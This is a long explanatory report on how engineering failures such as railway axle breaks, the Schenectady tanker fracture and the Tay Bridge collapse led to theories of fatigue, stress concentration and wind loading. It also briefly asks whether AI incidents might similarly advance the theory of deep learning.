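# How engineering failures and accidents have led to new theory, and whether AI incidents could do the same

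## The question and the mechanics it needs

Several branches of engineering science have accidents in their early history. After railway axles broke, engineers began to study metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that would each be harmless alone. After aircraft shook apart in flight and welded ships cracked in two, engineers developed theories that are now standard in engineering courses. Most accident investigations lead only to a stronger bolt, a new inspection or another regulation. When does investigating a failure produce theory rather than just a repair or a rule?

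On the night of 16 January 1943, the *Schenectady*, a new American tanker 152 metres long, suddenly broke in two amidships at its builder's dock in Portland, Oregon. The water was still and the wind light. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from a British welding research organization, gives the calculated deck stress as 68 newtons per square millimetre, far less than steel plate bears in an ordinary strength test. The crack started at a defective weld, where a design detail already raised the stress, and the investigating committee partly blamed poor welding procedures.

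An inquiry into the wartime ship failures could have ended with a demand for better welds, but TWI credits the failures with giving "a significant impetus to the study of brittle fracture", which is sudden cracking with little prior stretching of the metal. That impetus could have been a new theory, new funding for an existing one, or just a large number of tests. We need some mechanics to tell these apart.

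### Load, stress and strength

A load is any force that a structure has to carry, such as its own weight, a train or the wind. The same load will snap a thin rod and leave a thick one unharmed, so engineers divide the load by the area of the cross-section that carries it. The result is the stress, the force per unit area inside the material. For a pull $P$ on a rod of cross-section $A$,

$$\sigma = P/A.$$

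*Introduction to Elasticity* (Roylance, 2000), an MIT course text, explains why the pull a material can bear depends on its cross-sectional area. Chemical bonds hold each slice of the material to the next, and a slice with twice the area has twice as many bonds. A stick of chalk twice as thick has four times the area, so it can bear four times the pull. A longer stick is no stronger, and is probably a little weaker because it is more likely to contain a flaw.

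A material also changes shape under load. Strain, $\varepsilon$, is the stretch divided by the original length, and for small loads it is proportional to the stress, $\sigma$. This is Hooke's law, $\sigma = E\varepsilon$, where $E$ is a constant of the material, about 210,000 newtons per square millimetre for steel. Stiffness is the load needed to produce a given deformation. Strength is resistance to breaking, and engineers usually give it as the stress at which a sample fails. A part can be stiff enough but not strong enough, or the reverse.

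One of Roylance's examples shows how strength and stiffness enter a design. A steel rod has to hold up 10,000 pounds, about four and a half tonnes. The steel breaks at 1,200 newtons per square millimetre, which makes it much stronger than ship plate. The designer allows only half that stress, which gives a factor of safety of 2. The factor of safety is the load the rod can bear by calculation, divided by the load expected in use. A rod 0.38 inches in diameter is strong enough. But if the rod is 15 feet long and must not stretch by more than 0.3 inches, that diameter is too small, because the rod would stretch by about half an inch. The designer has to increase the diameter to half an inch, which raises the factor of safety to about 3.4, more than the 2 originally intended. Roylance remarks that many modern structures are stronger than they need to be for this reason, and that the extra strength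 has undoubtedly prevented some fractures.

A factor of safety protects against steel somewhat weaker than the strength listed in the tables, or a load somewhat heavier than the designer expected. It gives much less protection against a type of failure that the calculation left out.

Enlarging a structure can also use up its margin of safety. If a builder doubles every dimension, the structure's weight goes up eightfold but the area of its cross-sections only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. Galileo reportedly concluded from this that giants would be fragile, and Roylance concludes that enlarging a proven design is not a safe way to design. Builders have often done it anyway. In *Why Things Break*, Petroski (2007) describes a type of iron railway bridge that was used successfully from about 1830. Because of that success, engineers built it with longer spans and smaller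 factors of safety, until the longest one collapsed in 1847. He considers this drift natural in structures of all kinds.

### Stress concentration

The formula $P/A$ gives the average stress, but real parts have holes, corners, notches and cracks. The force that would have passed through the missing material goes around it, which raises the stress at the edge. Engineers call this local rise a stress concentration.

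Ernst Gustav Kirsch worked out the simplest case in 1898: a wide plate with a small round hole, under a steady pull. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stresses Around a Circular Hole* (1999) sets out the derivation. On a line through the centre of the hole, at right angles to the pull, the stress at distance $r$ from the centre of a hole of radius $a$ comes to

$$\sigma\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{2r^2} + \frac{3a^4}{2r^4}\right).$$

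At the edge, where $r = a$, this is three times the stress far from the hole. One radius further out, the stress is only 22 per cent higher than it is far from the hole. The factor of three does not depend on the hole's size as long as the plate is much wider than the hole, so a rivet hole multiplies the stress at its edge by as much as a porthole does.

A round hole is also a mild case. In 1913 the engineer Charles Inglis solved the problem for an ellipse, and DoITPoMS's *Inglis and the crack tip stress idea*, from a University of Cambridge teaching library, gives the result. If the ellipse has half-length $c$ across the pull and half-width $b$ along it, the stress at its tip is

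$$\sigma\left(1 + \frac{2c}{b}\right).$$

When $c = b$, the ellipse is a circle and the factor is again 3. When $c = 10b$, the factor is 21, which would raise the *Schenectady*'s stress of 68 newtons per square millimetre to more than 1,400.

Thirty years before the tanker broke, engineers could already calculate that the stress at one spot might be enormous even when the average was modest. Their formula was correct and well known, but they could not use it to predict when a crack would spread. As the ellipse narrows to a true crack, the calculated stress grows without limit, which implies that any sharp scratch should break any plate. Steel usually survives because it yields a little at the overloaded spot, and the neighbouring metal takes up some of the load. DoITPoMS also notes that Inglis's factor depends only on the shape of the crack, while experience shows that its length matters.

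### Natural frequency, damping and resonance

The loads discussed so far have been steady. Loads that come and go can do damage out of proportion to their size, which can be explained with the example of a child's swing.

Pull the swing back, let go, and it moves to and fro at its own rate. That rate is its natural frequency, one swing per second in the example in Physics LibreTexts' *Resonance*. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the natural frequency is

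$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}},$$

so a stiffer spring vibrates faster and a heavier mass more slowly. Bridge decks and aircraft wings have natural frequencies as well, usually several each, and a designer who makes them lighter or more flexible changes those frequencies whether or not anyone intended it.

A swing left alone dies down because friction and air resistance drain its energy, which is called damping. Physics LibreTexts simulates a vibrating mass that loses a tenth of its amplitude in each cycle. The amplitude starts at 1 metre and falls to 0.90 after one cycle, 0.81 after two, and 0.35 after ten.

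If someone pushes the swing once per second, in time with its own motion, each push adds to the last. The swing goes higher until damping removes as much in each cycle as the push adds. If each push adds 5 centimetres and the swing loses a tenth per cycle, it settles at about 50 centimetres. With half the damping, the same pushes bring it to a metre. If the person pushes twice per second instead, every other push meets the swing on its way back and stops it.

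Resonance is large vibration under an outside force that repeats at a structure's natural frequency. The rhythm has to come from outside the structure, and a steady wind has no rhythm of its own. Much of the argument about shaking bridges and aircraft has been about the source of the energy.

### What an investigation can yield

Engineers can find a good repair without a good theory. Petroski relates that in 1843 the Scottish engineer William Rankine advised railways to change the diameter of their axles gradually instead of in abrupt steps, so that the fibres of the iron would run unbroken. The advice was sound, and it came 55 years before Kirsch's calculation. But it gave engineers no way to work out how gradual the change had to be, or what to do about parts other than axles. In this report, a theory is something that gives answers for structures other than the one that broke.

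A broken ship like the *Schenectady* could lead to any of four results:

- A new theory. Somebody works out a law that nobody had before, for instance one that gives the length at which a crack in a steel plate will run on by itself.
- An existing theory, brought in from elsewhere or extended. Somebody had already found such a law for another material, and the accident prompts engineers to adapt it to steel.
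- New measurements of loads or materials. Laboratories break samples of ship plate at different temperatures and learn which steels turn brittle in the cold. The equations stay as they were and the numbers that go into them change.
- A lesson about organizations. The inquiry asks why the yard passed bad welds, and who could have stopped the work.

An accident may well lead to more than one of these. The easiest distinction to miss is between a new theory and a borrowed one, and it determines how much credit the accident deserves. If the theory had already been published, the accident helped it gain readers and funding, which is a real but smaller contribution.

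*工程失败与工程科学* ("Engineering Failure and Engineering Science"), by 蔚, 王 and 赵 (2020), similarly sorts the knowledge gained from a single case, the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, into theoretical tools, quantitative data, and standards and codes. The list above leaves out standards because a new standard is weak evidence of new understanding. It can rest on theory, on measurements, or on little more than a wish to prevent the same accident from happening again.

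The sociologist John Downer argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that some accidents don't lead to new theory. He begins with what Charles Perrow called "normal accidents" in 1984, which are chance combinations of small faults in systems whose many parts affect one another quickly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a filter blocked, backup valves were closed, a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve and its indicator both failed. Engineers learned nothing new about valves from the accident. Other sociologists look for warnings that an organization ignored, and they seek a remedy in changing the organization. Downer adds the "epistemic accident", which is caused by a false technical belief that engineers had good reason to hold. He expects such accidents mostly in innovative designs, and he expects them to recur because every copy of a design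 relies on the same false belief. He argues that they force engineers to revise what they thought they knew.

Downer's example is the Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Tests and theory had indicated that cracks in the fuselage would grow slowly and that any tear would stay small, but many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up at once. The case supports the "epistemic" category, though not cleanly, because the official investigators also faulted the airline's maintenance. The category also doesn't distinguish between a false belief that gives way to a new law of fracture and one that gives way only to a better figure for how fast cracks join.

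Dates separate them better. To classify an accident, one has to ask what engineers knew before it, what the investigators established, what followed, and how soon. A theory that appeared twenty years later, from people who never mention the accident, was little influenced by it. Even what the investigators established can stay in dispute for a long time. Petroski calls failure analyses "hypotheses heaped on hypotheses", because the structure is no longer standing to be tested and the evidence is usually incomplete. Pieces of the bridge that fell in 1847 were lost in the river, and engineers were still proposing new causes for its collapse about 160 years later.

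### Why the question arises for deep learning

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. It trains neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on up to billions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers in small steps to reduce errors on examples. No one can yet fully explain why it works. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners found their training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily work. They still expect a theory to emerge, and note that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, as aeroplanes did for aerodynamics. Those precedents concern machines that worked, so they don't show what failures contributed.

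An investigator of a neural network has much better access to evidence than an investigator of a bridge collapse. Simon and colleagues stress that a researcher can record every internal number during training and repeat the experiment at will, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing evidence. However, there is less pressure to find an explanation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grants that parts of deep learning rest on sound mathematics, but finds no adequate explanation of its successes, and observes that steady gains from more data and computing power have reduced the need for one. If a fault disappears in the next, larger model, researchers may never explain it because they no longer need to.

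This report is about whether an AI incident can help explain how the AI system itself works. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use or under test caused harm or acted in a seriously unintended way. Past engineering failures are the best available evidence on how an incident can lead to such an explanation. Writers who compare AI with past disasters have mostly studied other questions, such as how institutions fail. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI developers with the organizations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists organizational errors that recur across disasters and applies the list to AI.

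## Broken railway axles and the discovery of metal fatigue

On 8 May 1842 a train pulled by two locomotives left Versailles for Paris with about 770 people on board, many of them going home from celebrations of the king's saint's day. The train was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour near Meudon when an axle of the leading locomotive snapped. The locomotive derailed and scattered the contents of its firebox, and the carriages piled into it and caught fire. The railway had locked the passengers into their compartments, as was the custom on the Continent. The fire was so intense that nobody could establish the number of dead, and estimates range from 52 to 200.

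French railways stopped locking passengers in. A government commission also recommended testing how long axles last and replacing each one after it had run a safe distance. The rule was sensible, but the commission could not explain why a good axle would wear out just from running.

Engineers already knew that repeated loads could break iron. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) begins with Wilhelm Albert, a mining official in the Harz mountains, who built a machine to test the kind of conveyor chain that kept failing in the mines. He published the results in 1837, five years before the Versailles accident. Railways made the problem much more common and deadly.

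### Crystals or cracks

A railway axle turns while its load bends it, so each turn takes a spot on its surface from compression to an equal tension, as Hillmansen and Smith explain in *Assessing Fatigue Crack Growth in Railway Axles*. A wheel one metre across turns about 320 times per kilometre, so its axle goes through some 32 million reversals in 100,000 kilometres. Few earlier machine parts had gone through nearly as many. Axles that had run for years without any sign of weakness broke under loads they had carried every day.

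Most engineers in the 1840s believed that the iron itself had changed. Good wrought iron has a fibrous texture, a little like wood. They thought that use gradually turned the fibres into crystals, weakening the iron along its length until it broke under a shock it would once have survived. Their evidence was the broken surface, which often glittered with crystals. In 1849, as Petroski relates, a British royal commission on railway iron loaded cast-iron girders repeatedly and reported "a peculiar crystalline fracture". This seemed to confirm the idea, but cast iron is not fibrous to begin with, so the girders could not show that fibres had turned into crystals.

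In March 1843, ten months after the Versailles accident, Rankine gave the Institution of Civil Engineers in London a different account in *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals*. A journal is the narrower end of an axle, which turns in the bearing. Rankine first objected to the accepted argument because an axle that looks crystalline at the break may have been crystalline there since it was made. He then picked five specimens from a large collection of axles that had broken after two to four years of service. The iron in all five was still fibrous, and each had broken at the sharp corner where the journal met the thicker body. A smooth, regular crack ran around the neck to an average depth of half an inch. It seemed to have grown inwards from the surface until the sound iron left in the middle was too thin to withstand the shocks.

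This was strong evidence against crystallization, because the axles had deteriorated without it. Rankine's own explanation was weaker. He thought that fibres running straight into the body of the axle had less room to stretch, and snapped at the shoulder where their movement suddenly stopped. To test his remedy, he had several axles made with one end forged in a wide curve and the other shaped in the usual way. The ordinary ends broke at the first hammer blow, while the curved ends withstood five to eight. The result supported the new shape but did not show why it worked, since the curved ends differed from the ordinary ones in both their outline and the run of their fibres. The test also used a few heavy blows, which poorly imitate the millions of light bends an axle undergoes in service.

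Petroski reports that crystallization nevertheless remained the conventional explanation for the rest of the century. *An Investigation of the Fatigue of Metals* (Moore and Kommers, 1921), the report of a large American test programme, shows why it was so persuasive. A steel sample broken by repeated bending usually has two zones, a dull ring near the outside and a bright crystalline centre. The ring forms as small flaws slowly link up. The centre holds until it can no longer carry the load, then tears all at once along the cleavage planes of its grains. The metal had been crystalline all along. Engineers who blamed the crystals were looking at the part that broke last, rather than at the dull ring, where repeated loading had done its damage.

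### Wöhler's experiments

August Wöhler, a senior engineer on a Prussian railway, began by measuring the loads on axles. In work published in 1858 and 1860, which Schütz describes, he fitted gauges to freight and passenger cars and ran them for 22,000 kilometres on lines to Berlin. As an axle bent, levers moved a scriber across a zinc plate, and the longest scratch recorded the greatest bending of the trip. He converted the scratches to forces by bending the axle with a known force applied at the wheel rims. The greatest bending force in service was 1.33 times the force from the weight of the standing car. An ordinary factor of safety would cover that excess, so a single overload was an unlikely cause of the breaks.

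Wöhler then considered how often an axle had to bear the greatest force. This happened less than once per mile, and the bearings wore out the journals after about 200,000 miles, so an axle that could take 200,000 such bends would be safe for its whole life. This requirement combined a stress with a number of repetitions. Nobody had the data to tell which axles met it, so Wöhler had to estimate the permissible load.

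In a rotating-bending machine, a sample turns while a constant load bends it, so each revolution stretches and compresses every point on the surface once, as in an axle. The operator counts the turns until the sample breaks, then repeats the test with a new sample at a different load. Wöhler's first machine ran slowly. He built others to load samples in other ways, including twisting, and tested both smooth and notched samples. MxV Rail (2021), an American railway research company, used rotating-bending tests to compare modern rail steels.

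His final report appeared in 1870. Sendeckyj (2001), in *Constant life diagrams*, gives its general law in English: metal can break under repeated stresses that are all below the stress it would bear as a steady load, and the damage depends on the difference between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle. That difference is the stress range,

$$\Delta\sigma = \sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}.$$

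Suppose the stress in one bar varies between 150 and 200 newtons per square millimetre, always in tension, while another bar goes from a tension of 200 to a compression of 200. The greatest stress is the same in both, but the range is 50 in the first and 400 in the second, so the second will break much sooner. Wöhler concluded that parts under alternating tension and compression had to be stronger than parts under tension alone, in the ratio 9 to 5. A carriage spring can survive a very high stress because most of that stress is steady. The steady stress still does some harm, since the higher the maximum stress, the smaller the range that will cause a break.

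Wöhler also found that below a certain stress, called the endurance limit, samples seemed to survive any number of cycles. This limit differs from the elastic limit, the highest stress from which a metal springs back completely. Engineers had commonly assumed that metal could bear any number of loads below its elastic limit, but Moore and Kommers report that parts had broken at a quarter of that limit.

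Nobody can run a test forever, so the evidence for an endurance limit is always incomplete. In their survey of earlier work, Moore and Kommers call the limit "an assumption rather than a proved fact". They planned to test their own steels for up to 100 million reversals, which takes about ten weeks per sample at 1,000 turns a minute. They found that ten million reversals were enough to locate the limit in steel. Aluminium has no such limit and eventually fails even under small repeated stresses.

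In 1870, Wöhler wrote that engineers had blamed the broken axles on crystallization, earth magnetism "and other dark notions" before accepting that the axles were too weak.

### The stress-life curve

Wöhler published his results as tables. His successor in Berlin, Spangenberg, plotted them as curves, with the stress $S$ on the vertical axis and the number of cycles to failure $N$ on the horizontal. Engineers call this the stress-life curve, the S-N curve or the Wöhler curve. For steel it slopes downwards and then levels off at the endurance limit.

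In 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin found a simple formula for the sloping part, taking most of his constants from Wöhler's tests of decades earlier. In the notation of Moore and Kommers it is

$$S = K N^{-m},$$

where $K$ and $m$ depend on the material and, to some extent, on the way the test is made. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log S = \log K - m \log N,$$

which is a straight line on logarithmic paper. An engineer can therefore test a few samples at high stresses, where they break quickly, and draw a line to estimate the life at lower ones.

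The exponent $m$ is small, so life is very sensitive to stress. If $m$ is 0.1, for example, reducing the stress by 10 per cent nearly triples the life, and increasing it by 26 per cent cuts the life to a tenth. The formula has no endurance limit, so it implies that any stress will eventually break the metal. Moore and Kommers considered this an error on the safe side that made little difference to design below about ten million cycles.

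Curves like these let engineers put figures to Rankine's advice about shoulders. Moore and Kommers tested steel samples that narrowed from 0.40 to 0.275 inches in diameter. Compared with a very long, gentle taper, a square shoulder lowered the endurance limit by about 51 per cent. A shoulder rounded to a quarter-inch radius lowered it by only about 8 per cent, so a fairly modest rounding gave most of the benefit. A rough-turned surface lowered the limit by about 18 per cent compared with a highly polished one. These were measurements on particular steels, and a designer using a different metal or a more complicated shape still had to test it.

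### Miner's rule

The samples in these tests bear the same stress in every cycle, but real axles and wings do not. In 1945 the American engineer M. A. Miner published a rule for combining different stresses. Schütz points out that Arvid Palmgren in Sweden had stated it in 1924, and B. F. Langer in the United States in 1937. If a part goes through $n_1$ cycles at a stress that would break it after $N_1$, those cycles use up a fraction $n_1/N_1$ of its life. The part should fail when the fractions add up to one:

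$$\frac{n_1}{N_1} + \frac{n_2}{N_2} + \dots = 1.$$

Suppose a part would fail after 1,000,000 cycles at one stress or 100,000 at a higher one. It goes through 400,000 cycles at the lower stress and 50,000 at the higher, which use 0.4 and 0.5 of its life, or 0.9 in total. The remaining tenth is enough for another 100,000 cycles at the lower stress or 10,000 at the higher.

The rule gives 0.9 whichever stress comes first, but the order can matter. According to an MIT teaching module, the rule assumes that damage builds up at a constant rate. The lives $N_1$ and $N_2$ also come from tests on fresh samples. Schütz cites German tests of the late 1930s in which cycles at high stress lowered the whole stress-life curve for later cycles. If the 50,000 harsh cycles come first, they may start a crack that the milder cycles then lengthen, and the part may break before the sum reaches one. The rule also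 counts stresses below the endurance limit as harmless, because the life at such a stress is infinite, but they can extend a crack that larger stresses have started.

Identical samples also fail after different numbers of load cycles at the same stress, so a sum of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a tenth of the life is left. In *Fatigue Tests and Aircraft Life Evaluation*, Haas (1955) warned that the rule holds only under certain conditions, which might not apply to aircraft. Miner had also listed many restrictions, which according to Schütz would have made the rule unusable in practice if later users, including Miner himself, had taken them into account. Engineers kept using the rule because it was simple and its early rivals were not clearly better.

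### What the accidents contributed

A single accident could not have produced the stress-life curve. The Versailles accident provided one break, at an unknown stress and after an unknown number of turns. Wöhler needed many breaks at known stresses, with the number of turns counted for each, and only a laboratory could supply them. His final report came 28 years after the accident, Basquin's formula 68 years after it, and Miner's paper 103 years after it. Regular, ordinary failures probably did more than Versailles to keep the work going. Wöhler wrote that axles designed never to fail had failed in large numbers, and in 1854 a British engineer reported seeing a collection of hundreds, if not thousands, of broken axles. Moore and Kommers's programme grew out of wartime concern about aeroplane parts and welded ships.

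The resulting law is only partly a theory. It can be used to predict failure in axles that have not broken yet, but its constants must come from tests on the same metal, and Wöhler required special tests for riveted and keyed joints. *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles* (Smith and Hillmansen, 2004) describes the understanding gained from the early accidents as "phenomenological", meaning that it describes what happens without explaining the process behind it.

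Sendeckyj's history of bridge design shows that a good fit to Wöhler's fatigue data can prove little. Some nineteenth-century engineers fitted formulas to Wöhler's results, while others doubted the results and did not believe in fatigue. The doubters treated a passing train as a suddenly applied load and counted the stress from it twice. In 1899 an engineer found that their formula matched Wöhler's data better than a leading fatigue formula did.

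The stress-life curve, Basquin's formula and Miner's rule all leave out the length of a crack, although Rankine had measured cracks half an inch deep and Wöhler had seen barely visible ones in cast-steel axles grow by 20 millimetres or more over several years. An inspector who found a five-millimetre crack could not use any of them to work out how long the axle would last. Railways can now calculate this using laws of crack growth from later research. Hillmansen and Smith write that inspectors usually check an axle at about a third of the time that a detectable crack would need to break it. In Britain, an average of one or two axles broke each year over the 30 years before they wrote.

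## The Tay Bridge collapse and the measurement of wind loads

Wöhler could measure the load on an axle with levers and a zinc plate, but nobody had a comparable way to measure the wind load on a bridge. For the railway bridge over the Firth of Tay at Dundee, in Scotland, the engineer Thomas Bouch allowed for a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot, about 480 newtons per square metre. According to *Wind Theory*, a web page by the mathematician Tom Martin, this was the lowest figure anyone had recommended to him, and French and American engineers were using 40 to 50 pounds per square foot.

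Bouch had some official support. In 1869 he wrote to William Yolland, the chief inspector of railways, to ask whether he needed to consider wind for open lattice girders spanning up to 200 feet. Yolland replied that the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety, did not take it into account. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, another page on Martin's site, quotes both letters and adds that Bouch later lengthened the main spans to as much as 245 feet, which saved the cost of a pier.

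The Tay Bridge, about two miles long and then the longest in the world, opened to passengers in June 1878. Trains crossed the shipping channel inside thirteen raised spans known as the high girders. On the evening of 28 December 1879, in a gale blowing almost directly across the bridge, a train from Edinburgh entered these spans, and all thirteen fell into the firth with it, killing everyone aboard. Sources differ on the number of dead. The official reports, from which Jacqueline Banerjee has published extracts, put 74 or 75 people on the train, based on the ticket collectors' evidence. The Engineer's *January 1880 the aftermath of the Tay Bridge disaster* gives sixty known victims and 46 recovered bodies, with perhaps 75 dead in all. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, count 75 victims, 29 of whom were never found.

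A three-man Court of Inquiry, which included Yolland, blamed the collapse on the "insufficiency of the cross bracing and its fastenings" to withstand the gale. In a separate report, its chairman, Henry Rothery, called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly responsible.

### How the piers may have failed

Each pier under the high girders had six cast-iron columns in two groups of three, with diagonal iron ties between them. Wind acts on such a pier much as a hand pushes the top of a chair, and the legs nearest the hand tend to lift. Bolts held the columns down, but only to the top two courses of masonry, which could lift with them. In 2004 Martin and MacLeod, in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited*, described the collapse that their computer model of a pier predicted:

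1. With the train on the bridge, the windward columns begin to lift at a wind speed of about 53 miles an hour. The train's weight helps to hold the pier down, but the wind on its side does more to overturn it.
2. As the columns lift, the diagonal ties have to carry more of the load. The worst-loaded ties are at the second level above the base.
3. These ties fail at about 66 miles an hour if they are as weak as the weakest in the Court's tests, or at 68 if they are of average strength.

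According to *Wind Theory*, the tie above then takes on the extra load and fails too. The failures continue up the pier, leaving it with about a third of its sideways stiffness, and a column on the sheltered side then gives way.

Photographs of the wreck show lifted masonry on the windward side, as the model predicts. Witnesses put the wind at force 10 or 11 on the Beaufort scale, which also fits the model. But the wind speed at which the bracing fails is less certain than the figures make it seem. *The Tay Bridge disaster of 1879* (Martin and Shiels, 2026) gives it as at least 75 miles an hour.

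Bouch had overestimated the strength of the ties as well. Their design strength was 32.5 tons. David Kirkaldy, who ran a testing laboratory in London, pulled five tie assemblies apart for the Court, and they failed at an average of 22.2 tons. All of them broke at the lugs, the cast-iron projections that joined the ties to the columns. The foundry had cast the bolt holes with a taper and nobody had drilled them straight, so each bolt pressed on one edge of its hole. A pull $P$ that acts at a distance $e$ from the middle of a lug of thickness $c$ bends the lug as well as stretching it. If $A$ is the area of the cross-section, the greatest stress is

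$$\sigma = \frac{P}{A}\left(1 + \frac{6e}{c}\right).$$

Martin and MacLeod calculate that a lug with straight holes would have borne 59 tons, about 2.7 times the measured load. The formula gives the same ratio if the bolt pressed off centre by 0.28 of the lug's thickness, which the taper of the holes could easily have caused. Drilling straight holes would have strengthened the connection only a little, because the ties themselves broke at 25.6 tons in separate tests.

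### Wind or fatigue

Lewis and Reynolds, materials engineers at the Open University, argue that the bridge was already failing before the gale. Painters who worked on it in the summer of 1879 told the Court that it swayed severely whenever a train passed, and their evidence suggests that the top of a pier moved two or three inches. In October 1878 the bridge's inspector heard ties chattering and hammered pieces of iron into perhaps 150 loose joints. This stopped the noise but left those ties carrying little or no load. In enlarged photographs of the wreck, Lewis and Reynolds found lines on a broken lug like those left by a fatigue crack growing in stages. They conclude that trains had cracked many lugs before the night of the collapse.

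They also argue that the wind was too weak to bring down a sound bridge. The inquiry's experts calculated that toppling a pier would take a wind pressure of about 35 pounds per square foot. Benjamin Baker, an engineer who gave evidence for Bouch, examined exposed structures near the bridge and put the pressure at no more than 15. The Open University's *Tay Bridge disaster* notes that Baker pointed to the unbroken windows of the signal boxes at both ends of the bridge.

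Martin and MacLeod replied that trains had put the piers through an estimated 74,000 vibrations, whereas a modern cast iron of similar strength survives about a million full reversals at 47 per cent of its breaking stress. Using Miner's rule, they calculated that gusts had used up only 7 per cent of the lugs' fatigue life. Lewis and a colleague objected that Victorian iron was weaker than modern iron. In *Fatigue Theory*, Martin repeated the calculation with a higher natural frequency for the pier. This raised the number of train vibrations to 370,000 and the share of fatigue life used up by gusts to 16 per cent, or 62 per cent if the iron's endurance limit was a third of its breaking stress. Even these percentages may be too low, because the new calculation took the strength of the lugs as 40 tons, well above the 22.2 tons Kirkaldy had measured. The results range from 7 to 62 per cent, so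 they don't rule out fatigue as a contributing cause.

The weather records are better evidence for the wind. Martin and MacLeod found 1,696 readings from a station near Dundee, taken twice a day while the bridge stood. The only one above force 9 came less than two hours after the collapse. The bridge therefore probably fell in the worst storm it had been exposed to, but a badly cracked bridge would also be most likely to fall in a storm. Martin and Shiels report that structural engineers mostly favour wind as the main cause and forensic engineers mostly favour fatigue, though Martin is a party to the dispute. Both sides accept that the lugs were badly made.

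### A rule before the measurements

The experts at the inquiry could calculate the pressure that would topple a pier, but not the pressure that the gale had exerted. Many figures for wind pressure had already been published. *A Statistical Approach to the Treatment of Wind Loading on Tall Masts* (Davenport, 1961) reprints a table that the engineer John Smeaton gave the Royal Society in 1759. The table lists 10 pounds per square foot for a wind of 45 miles an hour, which is less than a storm, and 49 pounds for a hurricane of 100 miles an hour. Bouch's allowance was therefore low even by Smeaton's table, which was 120 years old when the bridge fell.

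Measurements in real gales were hard to interpret. Stanton's *Experiments on Wind-Pressure* cites two gales at Bidston Observatory, near Liverpool. The instruments recorded 79 miles an hour and 90 pounds per square foot in 1871, and 80 miles an hour and 64 pounds in 1877. Many engineers dismissed such readings as plainly wrong. Even if the readings were right, nobody knew whether the pressure measured on a small plate would act across a whole span.

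The Board of Trade appointed a committee on wind pressure, and in June 1881 a minister promised that its report would come shortly, according to Hansard. Baker's 1884 lecture *The Forth Bridge* summarizes the committee's advice. Designers should provide for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot and count the exposed surface as one to two times the area of the bridge's front, depending on how open the lattice was. The ironwork should have a factor of safety of 4, and the bridge as a whole a factor of 2 against overturning.

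Baker was by then designing a railway bridge over the Firth of Forth with John Fowler, and complained that the recommendations were "founded on no special experiments". The lecture shows that the rule of 56 pounds preceded Baker's own measurements, although Davenport later wrote that the figure came from them.

### Why small gauges read higher

Baker and Fowler set up three pressure boards on an island in the middle of the Forth. The largest was fixed and had an area of 300 square feet. The other two had areas of 1.5 square feet each; one was fixed and the other could turn to face the wind. Over two years, the pressure on the large board was on average about two-thirds of that on the small ones. In one group of westerly gales, for example, the turning board averaged 27 pounds per square foot and the large board 18.25.

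Baker's explanation was that wind near the ground never blows evenly, and that its fastest streams strike different parts of a large surface one after another. If a gust presses at 30 pounds per square foot on a tenth of the large board and the pressure on the rest is 15, the average on the large board is 16.5, but a small gauge in the path of the gust registers 30.

The gauges could also read too high. In a gale in January 1884, one of the small gauges registered 65 pounds, the top of its scale. Baker then produced the same reading by suddenly applying a pressure of no more than 20 pounds. The pointer was light, and its momentum carried it past the true pressure.

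Thomas Stanton, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, saw that Baker's comparison did not settle whether a board's size itself affected the wind pressure on it. Baker had compared the highest daily readings of each gauge. A small board is more likely to register an extreme, so it could show a higher maximum even if the average pressure on both boards was the same. To settle the question, Stanton needed to measure the pressure and the wind speed at the same moment.

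### Stanton's channel and tower

Stanton began in 1902 with plates of up to four square inches in a channel two feet wide, where a fan drove a steady current of air. The pressure rose with the square of the speed:

$$P = kV^2,$$

where $P$ is in pounds per square foot, $V$ is in miles per hour, and $k$ depends on the shape of the object. For small round and square plates, Stanton found a $k$ of 0.0027. An earlier experimenter, Froude, had obtained 0.0036 by moving a plate through the air on a carriage.

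For the open-air tests, Stanton put up a 50-foot steel windmill tower and mounted boards of 25, 50 and 100 square feet on it. Each board pressed on a thin steel diaphragm, and pipes carried the change in air pressure behind it down to a gauge on the ground. Observers took readings only when the wind and the pressure held steady for a few seconds, and collected about two hundred for each board. The values of $k$ were 0.00320, 0.00318 and 0.00322. Within this range of sizes, area made almost no difference to the pressure at a given wind speed. Baker's small gauges had read higher because the wind was uneven, not because pressure is generally higher on small surfaces.

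Stanton then tested a lattice girder 29 feet long. Its $k$, measured per square foot of metal facing the wind, was 0.00405, or 1.26 times that of a flat board. A small brass copy in the channel gave almost the same ratio, 1.25. A designer could therefore test a model of a bridge in a channel and scale the result up to the full structure.

At 68 miles an hour, the speed at which Martin and MacLeod's average ties fail, $V^2$ is 4,624, and the formula gives these pressures:

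| Surface | $k$ | Pressure at 68 mph, pounds per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Small plate in a channel (Stanton) | 0.0027 | 12.5 |
| Large boards in the open air (Stanton) | 0.0032 | 14.8 |
| Plate on a moving carriage (Froude) | 0.0036 | 16.6 |
| Lattice girder in the open air (Stanton) | 0.00405 | 18.7 |

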